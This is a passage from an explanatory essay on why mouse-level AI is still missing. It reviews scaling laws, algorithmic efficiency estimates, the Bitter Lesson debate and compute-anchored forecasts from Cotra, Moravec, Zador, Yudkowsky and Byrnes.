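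| 1989 methods, 50,000 images | 2.74% |
| Later methods, 50,000 images | 1.25% |

The later methods removed about 60% of the errors without making the finished network any larger or slower to run. They needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could have trained for that long, so their computer could have produced much better results than anybody then knew how to get from it. The true improvement may be a little smaller, because Karpathy could see the test results while choosing what to change.

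More images also helped, but training on them took more computing. Karpathy's network went through the 50,000 images 100 times, which is about 30 times as much training as in 1989 and would have taken the workstation three months. Repeating the original images more often did not help much.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A transformer of the same size did worse than the old design, and several other well-known inventions are useful only in much larger networks. He concluded that someone in 1989 with all the knowledge of 2022 would still have needed a bigger computer to improve the results much further.

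### AlexNet

LeCun's basic design transformed image recognition 23 years later, when much more data and computing were available. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Like the 1989 network, it applied each small detector across the whole picture and learned from examples what to detect.

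The photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li conceived in 2006, according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*. The contest supplied 1.2 million of them for training. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, which had launched at about $500 each.

That training took roughly 5×10^17 FLOP. The 1989 workstation ran the digit network at about 250,000 FLOP/s, so it would have needed about 60,000 years to do the same training. This is the best case for Moravec's view that good ideas can go unused for decades because computers are too slow. Researchers can't easily find out that an idea works if they can't run it. LeCun (2019) also wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that available hardware and software had greatly influenced neural network research.

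But cheap graphics cards were not enough. Other researchers had already used them to win smaller image contests in 2011. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, so if it had been trained on only a few thousand photographs, it would probably have memorised them instead of learning to recognise new ones. AlexNet also used some newer ideas, including the simpler units and the random switching-off that Karpathy later added to the 1989 network. Its success shows that the combination of computing power, data and algorithms worked, but not how much each contributed.

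### More compute with the same method

Language models have made it possible to measure the parts separately. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described the loss L with a formula known as a scaling law:

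L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

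Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from Hoffmann's published charts:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this to Google DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same compute, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss |
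|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Ten times the compute would reduce the avoidable part of Chinchilla's loss by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Each further tenfold increase would remove about a third of what was left.

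Compute also can't replace data indefinitely. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892. The loss doesn't change abruptly when a model's parameters outnumber a mouse's synapses, which supports Muehlhauser's view that there is no single threshold, at least for predicting text. Particular abilities can still appear more suddenly than the loss falls, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses these "emergent abilities" as one complication of the smooth trend.

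The formula is more reliable as a general description than as a precise guide to dividing compute between model size and data, and researchers have corrected that guidance several times. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they advised 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice and trained many of the large models of the next two years on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

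They thought Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly by using the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training, for runs of every length. This made short runs look less effective than they could have been. Most of the group's models were also small.

Hoffmann's paper contained an error too. One of its three methods implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two supported the 20 that Chinchilla used. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program estimating the constants had stopped too early, and their corrected version gives about 20. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) confirms that parameters and tokens should grow almost equally, but one of its calculations puts the best ratio at 36.

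The formula may need replacing. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical methods fit Hoffmann's results better, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula with smaller prediction errors in most of its tests. Another complication is that developers are running short of new text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the law in which text helps less each time it is repeated.

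### The same performance for less compute

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and finding how much less compute later methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet and found that the compute needed to match it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes this as efficiency doubling every 16 months. With 2019 methods, Krizhevsky's two graphics cards might have trained an equally good network in about three hours instead of five to six days.

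Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated that the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet halves every nine months. Their estimate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its 95% confidence interval as four to 25 months.

Algorithms for language models seem to have improved just as fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of about 22,000 times over the whole period. The paper still attributed more of the improvement in performance to growth in compute than to better algorithms.

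More recent estimates of how quickly methods become more efficient vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an improvement of two to six times a year, while the compute used to train the largest models has grown about five times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess was 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. But he found such fast progress suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the later model's methods would be a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

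### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some inventions may save a larger share of compute the more of it a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models. They replaced parts of a modern transformer with older versions and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so using them all together saved less than multiplying their individual savings would suggest.

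Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. For each tenfold increase in compute, the avoidable part of the loss fell by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. This small difference compounds, so the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a rather poor level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Choosing a better balance of parameters and text, as Hoffmann recommended, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7.

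With smaller improvements included, the total gain from algorithms was about 3,360 times. At 10^16 FLOP, it might be only 20 times, less than the expected gain from a decade of hardware improvements. The gain from algorithms therefore depends on the amount of compute, so one can't simply multiply the two. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come from a few inventions and steadily larger computers.

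The large-scale figures depend on extending the trend far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two trends by a quarter shifts the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers. The basic finding still seems likely to hold, because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range the researchers measured.

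This matters for the mouse because a $1,000 computer is at the small end of this range. A 2014 computer with a GTX 980 could do about 4×10^18 FLOP in a month, less than a three-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Somebody training an artificial mouse on it would have gained much less from newer methods than a large laboratory. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates, from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, that algorithmic progress was about half as fast for training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It adds that larger computers make inventions like the transformer easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer clearly beats an LSTM given enough compute.

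*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reading, in which researchers found methods that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have found methods that make better use of small computers. A mouse's brain suggests that such methods exist, but not that people would have found them by now.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

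Measurements of algorithmic progress often include improvements in data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argued that much of the improvement credited to algorithms comes from better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining seven language model designs with seven public datasets, each typical of its year between 2019 and 2025. The resulting models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

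At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest contained pages that a program had selected from a much larger collection as likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han think newer designs still mattered, mainly because they let developers train much larger models without the training breaking down. A small experiment can't measure that benefit. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, which can also learn from a lot of mediocre text.

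Adding data on human behaviour greatly improved Figure's household robots, which is a rough parallel to the experiments on language. A lack of suitable data may therefore limit machines' physical skills more than a lack of compute does.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually work best, by a large margin. He wrote that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with much more computing overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

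In the first of the chess tests, hippke summarised Sutton's essay as saying that growth in computing matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. The test contradicts that summary, because Stockfish's algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude. But Sutton was recommending better algorithms, specifically those that keep improving as computers get faster. The transformer, with its growing lead over the LSTM, is a good example.

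The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in an essay, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that networks like AlexNet succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into designing the network and collecting its data. Karpathy couldn't match the 1989 network with an equally small transformer, which supports Brooks because transformers have less knowledge about images built in. With far more data and computing, transformers have since matched or beaten networks that have this knowledge built in at recognising images, as Sutton would predict.

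The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected in 2019 that computation is not enough when data are scarce. A program can generate unlimited games of chess or Go because it has the exact rules. It can't generate unlimited data for most problems in the physical world, so it needs some built-in knowledge to make the most of limited experience. This objection is strong for a mouse, which learns a maze from about ten rewards. Sutton's examples also come largely from the processor-limited fields that Hanson warned Moravec about in 1998.

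Sutton's essay is hard to test because it gives no deadline. If mouse-level AI arrived in 2040 through learning on enormous computers, Sutton would be right, even though a robot company that followed his advice in 2014 would have failed.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who regard large language models as the best confirmation of his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models depend heavily on knowledge people have written down, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. So the best-known advocate of relying on computation thinks animal-like learning is still largely unsolved.

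His own research suggests one reason. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they are trained on a long series of new tasks. The researchers largely prevented this by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units. A mouse needs to keep learning throughout its life, and a faster computer alone would not stop a network from losing that ability.

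Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, also sees a return to new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the period from 2026 as another age of research.

### Why there is no scaling law for mice

Nobody has run these experiments on anything like the full behaviour of a mouse, and the existing results don't transfer easily. Chess programs can be compared by their ratings, image classifiers by their error rates on ImageNet, and language models by how well they predict text. There is no comparable score for how well a machine copes in an unfamiliar barn, where it might be good at finding food but fail to notice an owl.

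Algorithmic progress is even harder to measure, because the usual method starts from a level of performance that some program has already reached. If the compute needed for a task halved every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 260,000 in twelve years. But nobody had mouse-level AI in 2014, so there is no starting amount of compute to divide by that factor. Nor can one be derived from the chess result, since hippke expected many other problems to need a minimum amount of compute however good the algorithm, and gave the example of running a self-driving car on an Atari.

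There is little evidence from mouse-like tasks, and some of it contradicts the scaling laws. In the fog competition, a very small network beat a much deeper one. This may be only because the training landscape had too little variety for a large network to learn from. Testing this would require training the same design at several sizes, with several amounts of experience, and counting how often each version succeeded in places not used in training.

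## The cost of finding an intelligent program

When $1,000 first bought more operations per second than a mouse brain performs, a cheap computer could at most run a finished program with a mouse's intelligence, and nobody had such a program. Searching for one can take vastly more computation than running it. Similarly, someone who knows the combination to a bicycle lock can open it in a second, but a thief may have to try thousands of combinations.

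This reply to the puzzle is correct, but people could use it to explain the absence of mouse-level AI indefinitely unless someone estimates how much computation the search should take. Estimates based on the life of one animal, the way neural networks learn and the whole history of evolution differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

### A mouse's lifetime of computation

A mouse does all its own learning in about two years, or 6.3×10^7 seconds. At the middle estimate of 10^12 FLOP/s, its brain does this much in that time:

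10^12 × 6.3×10^7 ≈ 6×10^19 FLOP

The table compares this with the compute used to train well-known networks. The figure for GPT-3 is based on six FLOP per parameter for each of its 300 billion training tokens. The figure for 2026 is based on the assumption that the compute used for the largest models has kept growing fivefold a year since GPT-3.

| | FLOP | Mouse lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5×10^17 | 0.008 |
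| One month on a GTX 980 (2014) | 4×10^18 | 0.06 |
| A mouse's life | 6×10^19 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 | 5,000 |
| Largest models of 2026, approximate | 5×10^27 | 80 million |

One graphics card from 2014 could have done a mouse brain's lifetime of arithmetic in about 17 months, slightly faster than the mouse. A mouse is adult at about eight weeks, and the card could have done that much arithmetic in 40 days. The total would still be feasible if the estimate for the brain were far too low. At 10^14 FLOP/s, a mouse's lifetime would take a fiftieth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and at the 10^16 FLOP/s needed for a detailed copy of the brain, it would take twice as much as GPT-3.

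Mouse-level AI therefore can't be missing because we lack the computing power to match a mouse's lifetime of computation. If somebody had written a program that learned as well as a newborn mouse's brain and fit in the card's memory, a hobbyist could have used it to train a mouse-level AI by 2016.

The calculation leaves out the mouse's surroundings. A program that learns in a simulated barn also needs computing power to simulate the barn and the program's body, and a robot in a real barn gains experience no faster than a mouse. The calculation also starts with a newborn's brain, which already has suitable regions, connections and ways of learning. Researchers have to find those, or something else that works.

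### If machines learn less efficiently

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute such a search would take. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020. By this she meant AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

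One of Cotra's estimates starts with the computation a brain does in a person's life. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about a thousand, mainly because artificial networks learn much less from the same experience. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. She also cited a brief comparison by Christiano in which man-made devices tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

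The same allowance for a mouse gives 6×10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra called optimistic for 2020, this would have cost about $600,000. She gave this approach only a 5% chance of being right for transformative AI, partly because if so little money were enough, some company would already have spent it. That reason is weaker for mouse-level AI, because nobody would expect to profit from it.

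Cotra put more trust in estimates based on how neural networks learn. They use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP/s the network needs to run, and P is its number of parameters. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the network acts before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. The rest of the formula is the number of these episodes it needs. For a mouse, F is 10^12. Cotra usually assumed a thirtieth as many parameters as FLOP/s, which gives 3.3×10^10 parameters and 4.5×10^11 episodes. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give a similar number, 6.7×10^11.

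| Horizon | Training a mouse, FLOP | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 4.5×10^23 | 14,000 years |
| One hour | 1.6×10^27 | 50 million years |
| One day | 4×10^28 | 1.2 billion years |
| Two years | 3×10^31 | 900 billion years |

With a horizon of one second, training a mouse-level AI takes slightly more compute than training GPT-3 did, and any large laboratory could have paid for it since 2020. With a horizon of an hour, it takes about a third of the compute used to train the largest models of 2026. With a horizon of a whole life, it takes thousands of times more compute than anyone has used.

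Nobody knows which row is right. A mouse can tell within a second that it misjudged a jump, but may take weeks to find out that it built its nest in a bad place. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She also listed ways to shorten it, such as having people reward good early moves, and thought that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

She herself applied the formula to something close to a mouse. She supposed that a network needs a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power to master an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, and estimated that training it would take 2×10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. She thought this explained why nobody had done it. The numbers in her report multiply to 4×10^26 FLOP, but they give her answer if the network has one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s, as she assumed elsewhere.

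The experience needed for training may be harder to get than the compute. People had already written the text that language models learn from, but nobody has recorded 50 million years of mouse life. Readers of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky's defense of his colleague Cotra's report, argued about this problem. One thought a lack of suitable data and training environments could matter so much that an analysis based on compute was of little use. Another replied that a company spending $10 billion on compute could spend a tenth as much on 2,000 trained people to build environments for five years. That is a good answer for tasks that companies care about, but it explains less about mouse-level AI, since no company has hired people to build environments for training mouse-like abilities.

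### Evolution as an earlier search

A newborn mouse learns quickly because evolution has already shaped much of how its brain works. Cotra estimated how much computation this took by adding up what all animal brains have computed since the first neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm, doing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, or a few hundred million years, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

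The lifetime estimate is about 16,000 times lower for a mouse than for a person, but the evolution estimate is nearly the same for both, because the ancestors of mice go back as far as ours. If engineers had to repeat evolution's search, finding a mouse-level program would take about 20 trillion times the compute of the largest models of 2026, nearly as much as finding a human-level one. The speed of a $1,000 computer would then be irrelevant.

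Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough even for transformative AI. Evolution was a wasteful search. The number of worms depended on how many the world could feed, not on how many the search needed, and many animals died through bad luck rather than bad design. AlphaStar's entire training used less compute than all animal brains together have typically used in one second. If engineers were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which may have resembled tiny jellyfish.

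The estimate may still be too low. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it in a 2023 review, it counts the computation that animals did but not their environment. Engineers would also have to simulate the oceans, weather and predators that animals evolved with, though presumably in much less detail.

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec counted lives instead of FLOP. He assumed that engineers could develop AI by a feasible amount of trial and error, because evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures. He didn't explain the number, and it looks far too small to include all animals, since Cotra estimated that a thousand times as many were alive at any one moment. He may have meant only the larger animals, or only our ancestors and their close relatives.

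The total compute of 10^18 lives depends on the animal. For nematodes living two or three weeks each, it is about 10^28 FLOP, only a few times more than was used to train the largest models of 2026. For mice, it is 6×10^37 FLOP. Moravec also thought that engineering had already repeated much of evolution's progress. Robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar barn, which suggests that engineering had more left to repeat than he expected.

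### Rules instead of wiring

A mouse inherits what evolution found mostly through its genome, which is small. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* that a genome can't list a brain's connections one by one and must contain rules for growing them. Listing the targets of a mouse brain's 2×10^11 synapses, at 27 bits each, would take about 700 gigabytes. The mouse genome holds 750 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of that, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain.

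Zador concluded that animals learn fast because their brains are already suitably wired at birth, not because they have a better general method of learning than machines do, and that much of what they do needs little learning at all. Digging is an example. In 2013 Jesse Weber and colleagues crossed a species of deer mouse that digs long burrows with one that digs short burrows. They found that three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel and that another affected whether the animal dug an escape tunnel.

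A mouse program should be easier to find because the part that evolution supplied must fit in the genome, which holds less than 750 megabytes. Cotra estimated the computing needed by supposing that training has to find only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. On that assumption, a network with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power would need about 2.7×10^23 FLOP to become a fast learner of new games, which would cost two or three million dollars instead of $200 million.

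She was sceptical because researchers who could easily afford two million dollars had tried to build such fast learners and failed. That evidence has since weakened. In January 2023 Google DeepMind reported that an agent called AdA learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world about as quickly as people did. It had at most a few hundred million parameters, fewer than the genome has bytes. But AdA had trained on an enormous number of tasks, and the new ones resembled those much more than a barn would.

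A short description can also be very hard to find. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues showed that a small network could act as a genome and generate the connections of a network orders of magnitude larger. Before any training, the large network performed nearly as well as an ordinary trained one. However, they got the small network by compressing solutions that training had already found, so their method didn't reduce the computation needed for the original search. A program that began with almost no built-in structure and learned as well as a mouse from only a mouse's few weeks of experience would count against Zador's argument.

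### Whether evolution's success was luck

Moravec's argument assumes that if blind evolution could find intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this assumption. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it never did on a trillion others. Our existence therefore may not show that intelligence is easy to find. Evolution could have needed a series of lucky accidents, and engineers would have to make up for that luck with much more searching.

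The problem applies to mice because our ancestors included small, mouse-like mammals. If people could not have evolved without them, we were bound to find them in our past, however unlikely they were to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that looking at animals outside our own line of descent could at least partly rescue the argument, since we would be here whether or not those animals had become clever. Octopuses and bees both learn and find their way around, and their last common ancestor with mammals, which lived well over 500 million years ago, probably had a very simple nervous system. These abilities seem to have evolved several times, so they are unlikely to have depended on one extraordinary accident. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestors, so the evidence doesn't show that the earlier steps were easy. This matters less for mouse-level AI than it might seem,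 because engineers already have artificial neurons that learn.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that all such estimates are close to worthless, because brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes his comparison with electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could draw 20 watts. Applied to mice, that method would have predicted mouse-level AI more than a century ago, when torch batteries could already supply the roughly one hundredth of a watt that a mouse's brain uses.

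Yudkowsky made the same objection to Moravec and to Cotra. Moravec had counted the operations of a finished brain, and Cotra corrected this by counting the operations needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought she had only replaced one irrelevant number with another, because the compute required depends on what researchers know, and their knowledge grows in ways nobody can plot on a chart.

Karnofsky replied that electricity would be a reasonable guide if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. Computation does seem to have followed this pattern. He also defended Cotra's figures as a soft upper limit rather than a prediction of how AI would arrive. Once somebody can afford to build AI by brute force, they will probably build it that way or by a cheaper method. On the evolution estimate,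 he thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work. He suspected that a network of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it became. For language, that prediction has held up poorly, although developers have since added other kinds of training. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that nothing like the change of approach Yudkowsky expected had happened, and that progress since 2020 had mostly come from more compute.

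Cotra's forecast has not done well either. Her report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022). Alexander now considers this about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her assumption that better methods would make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year, since later estimates put the gain at about 200%. Cotra had said that she researched this part least. Yudkowsky's criticism of the report was better than his own prediction, because he thought nobody could forecast the rate of improvement.

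If methods for training artificial animals had also improved threefold every year since 2020, the mouse run with a one-hour horizon would now take about 2×10^24 FLOP, well within a large laboratory's budget, instead of 1.6×10^27. Nobody has measured whether the gains in training language models carry over to artificial animals.

Yudkowsky's view is consistent with the lack of mouse-level AI, but it would have been consistent with almost any other outcome too. It would be hard to defend if machines kept matching the abilities of one animal after another just when they matched that animal's computing power.

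### Matching machines with animals

Cotra used a rough version of that test to check her estimates. They implied that the best networks of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing obviously inconsistent with this. If training took ten orders of magnitude more compute than she estimated, those networks should have been nowhere near as capable as even a fruit fly. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should already have matched primates or large birds.

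The check rules out very little, because it would miss an error of several orders of magnitude in either direction. The honeybee study made the same comparison more carefully. Its network sorted pictures using about a thousandth of a bee's computation, which is within the range that Cotra's estimates allow. But both comparisons rely on somebody's judgement that a network is about as capable as a particular animal.

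That judgement has become harder since 2020. The largest models are now trained with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 and are far better at mathematics. Yet robots still cope with an unfamiliar home worse than a mouse would. The contrast makes more sense if the horizon, meaning how long a system must wait for feedback, matters as much as the size of the brain, because a model trained on text gets feedback on every word.

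The absence of mouse-level AI is strong evidence against a training requirement of 10^20 FLOP, weak evidence against 10^23 and no evidence against 10^28. If the methods of 2014 had needed only as much compute as a mouse's brain uses in its lifetime, about 10^20 FLOP, thousands of people could have trained an artificial mouse in the course of ordinary work, and probably somebody would have. If training one takes about 10^23 FLOP, as GPT-3 did, only a few dozen organisations could have paid for it, and none of them has seriously tried.

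### Byrnes on cheap hardware

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the missing piece is knowledge of how the brain learns. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, a program as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers would have spent about three years improving the program after the basic method became widely known.

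Byrnes argued that a human brain passes 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through its synapses each second, and that one FLOP is enough for each spike. The card does about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, so by this count it already roughly matches the brain. He expected that programming the brain's method directly, instead of imitating neurons, would reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100. He compared this with doing a sum on a laptop, which is far quicker than making the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the sum. Similarly, a program that imitated the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz computer, but rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

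Byrnes also thought that a brain stores much less than one would guess from its number of synapses. He first estimated that an adult's useful knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes or less. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

Dividing Byrnes's figures for the human brain by 1,400, the ratio of human to mouse neurons, gives 7×10^10 FLOP/s and about 70 megabytes for a mouse. A GTX 980 had 4 gigabytes, so on this view it did not have the memory shortage that made the 2014 claim look weak. Eight weeks of learning at that speed takes about 3×10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet's training. If Byrnes is right, ordinary computers have been able to train and run an artificial mouse for well over a decade, and we lack only the knowledge of how to build one.

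The part about learning is the most doubtful. Byrnes observed that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work, whereas Karnofsky had put the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes had no good explanation and suggested that different methods have different ratios. He also mentioned an explanation from Shulman, who thinks that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years but that animals die first. If so, brains are large because size helps them learn from little experience, and a small program might not be able to do the same.

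Byrnes similarly corrected his own view, coming to think that a learner needs far more storage than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many guesses that turn out to be wrong. Engineers can compress a large network after training, which works well for a program that has finished learning. But mouse-level AI has to keep learning in new places, so it may need the extra storage permanently.

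Byrnes and Zador disagree about how much the newborn brain's built-in structure contributes. Byrnes thinks that a small team could find the necessary built-in settings by trial and error once it understood the learning method. Zador thinks that the built-in structure accounts for much of what an animal can do. Zador seems more likely to be right about mice, which can manage on their own within weeks, than about people, who can take twenty years to learn a profession such as engineering.

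Byrnes listed ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with larger computers. His view would look wrong if neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns, programmers implemented it, and the program still needed a data centre after several years of improvement.

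### Computing power as a limit on research

If knowledge is what is missing, more computing power may still be the way to get it. Moravec's remark about lottery tickets suggests that research needs many attempts, so useful methods should appear well after a single attempt becomes affordable. If somebody has a fixed budget and needs T attempts, the delay is:

delay = log10(T) × years for computing to become ten times cheaper

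Suppose $1,000 of hardware could make one attempt at building a mouse-level AI in 2014, and success takes a thousand attempts. The same budget would cover all thousand in 2026 if prices fell tenfold every four years, as Grace estimates, or in about 2031 at the rate Epoch AI measured for data-centre chips between 2023 and 2025. Consumer graphics cards became less than seven times faster per dollar in eleven years, which would put the date after 2050. We would therefore expect a single hobbyist to lack mouse-level AI in 2026, even if computing power is the only obstacle.

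However, a thousand hobbyists could have made all the attempts at once, and large laboratories could have made far more. With the compute used for one large 2026 model, a laboratory could run 80 million mouse lifetimes. That is enough for 80,000 attempts if each takes a thousand lifetimes, or three if each needs the compute implied by Cotra's one-hour horizon. Computing power therefore seriously limits the search for a mouse-level program only if each attempt takes vastly more compute than one mouse lifetime.

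The history of the transformer suggests that decisive experiments can be small. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017, and by their estimate the larger of their two main models took 2.3×10^19 FLOP to train, about a third of the computation a mouse's brain does in its lifetime. A hobbyist with a GTX 980 graphics card could have repeated that run in about six months. But Google's researchers had also tried many variants, and they knew what to try because of years of experiments on other networks. The published figure covers only the successful run, and nobody has added up the computation used in the unsuccessful ones.

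Moravec expected companies to find the best balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". Hanson noticed that if research were purely a number of attempts, and a million researchers could work together as efficiently as ten, the best plan would, oddly, be to stop all research until hardware was cheap enough and then hire a million people at once. In practice, researchers need the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones, and that takes time however fast their computers are.

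If the bottleneck is the number of attempts, a laboratory that built a good simulated barn and ran millions of varied learners in it should make steady progress towards mouse-level AI, and a tenfold larger budget should speed it up noticeably. If the bottleneck is a principle that nobody has thought of, most of those runs would fail in the same way, even with the larger budget.
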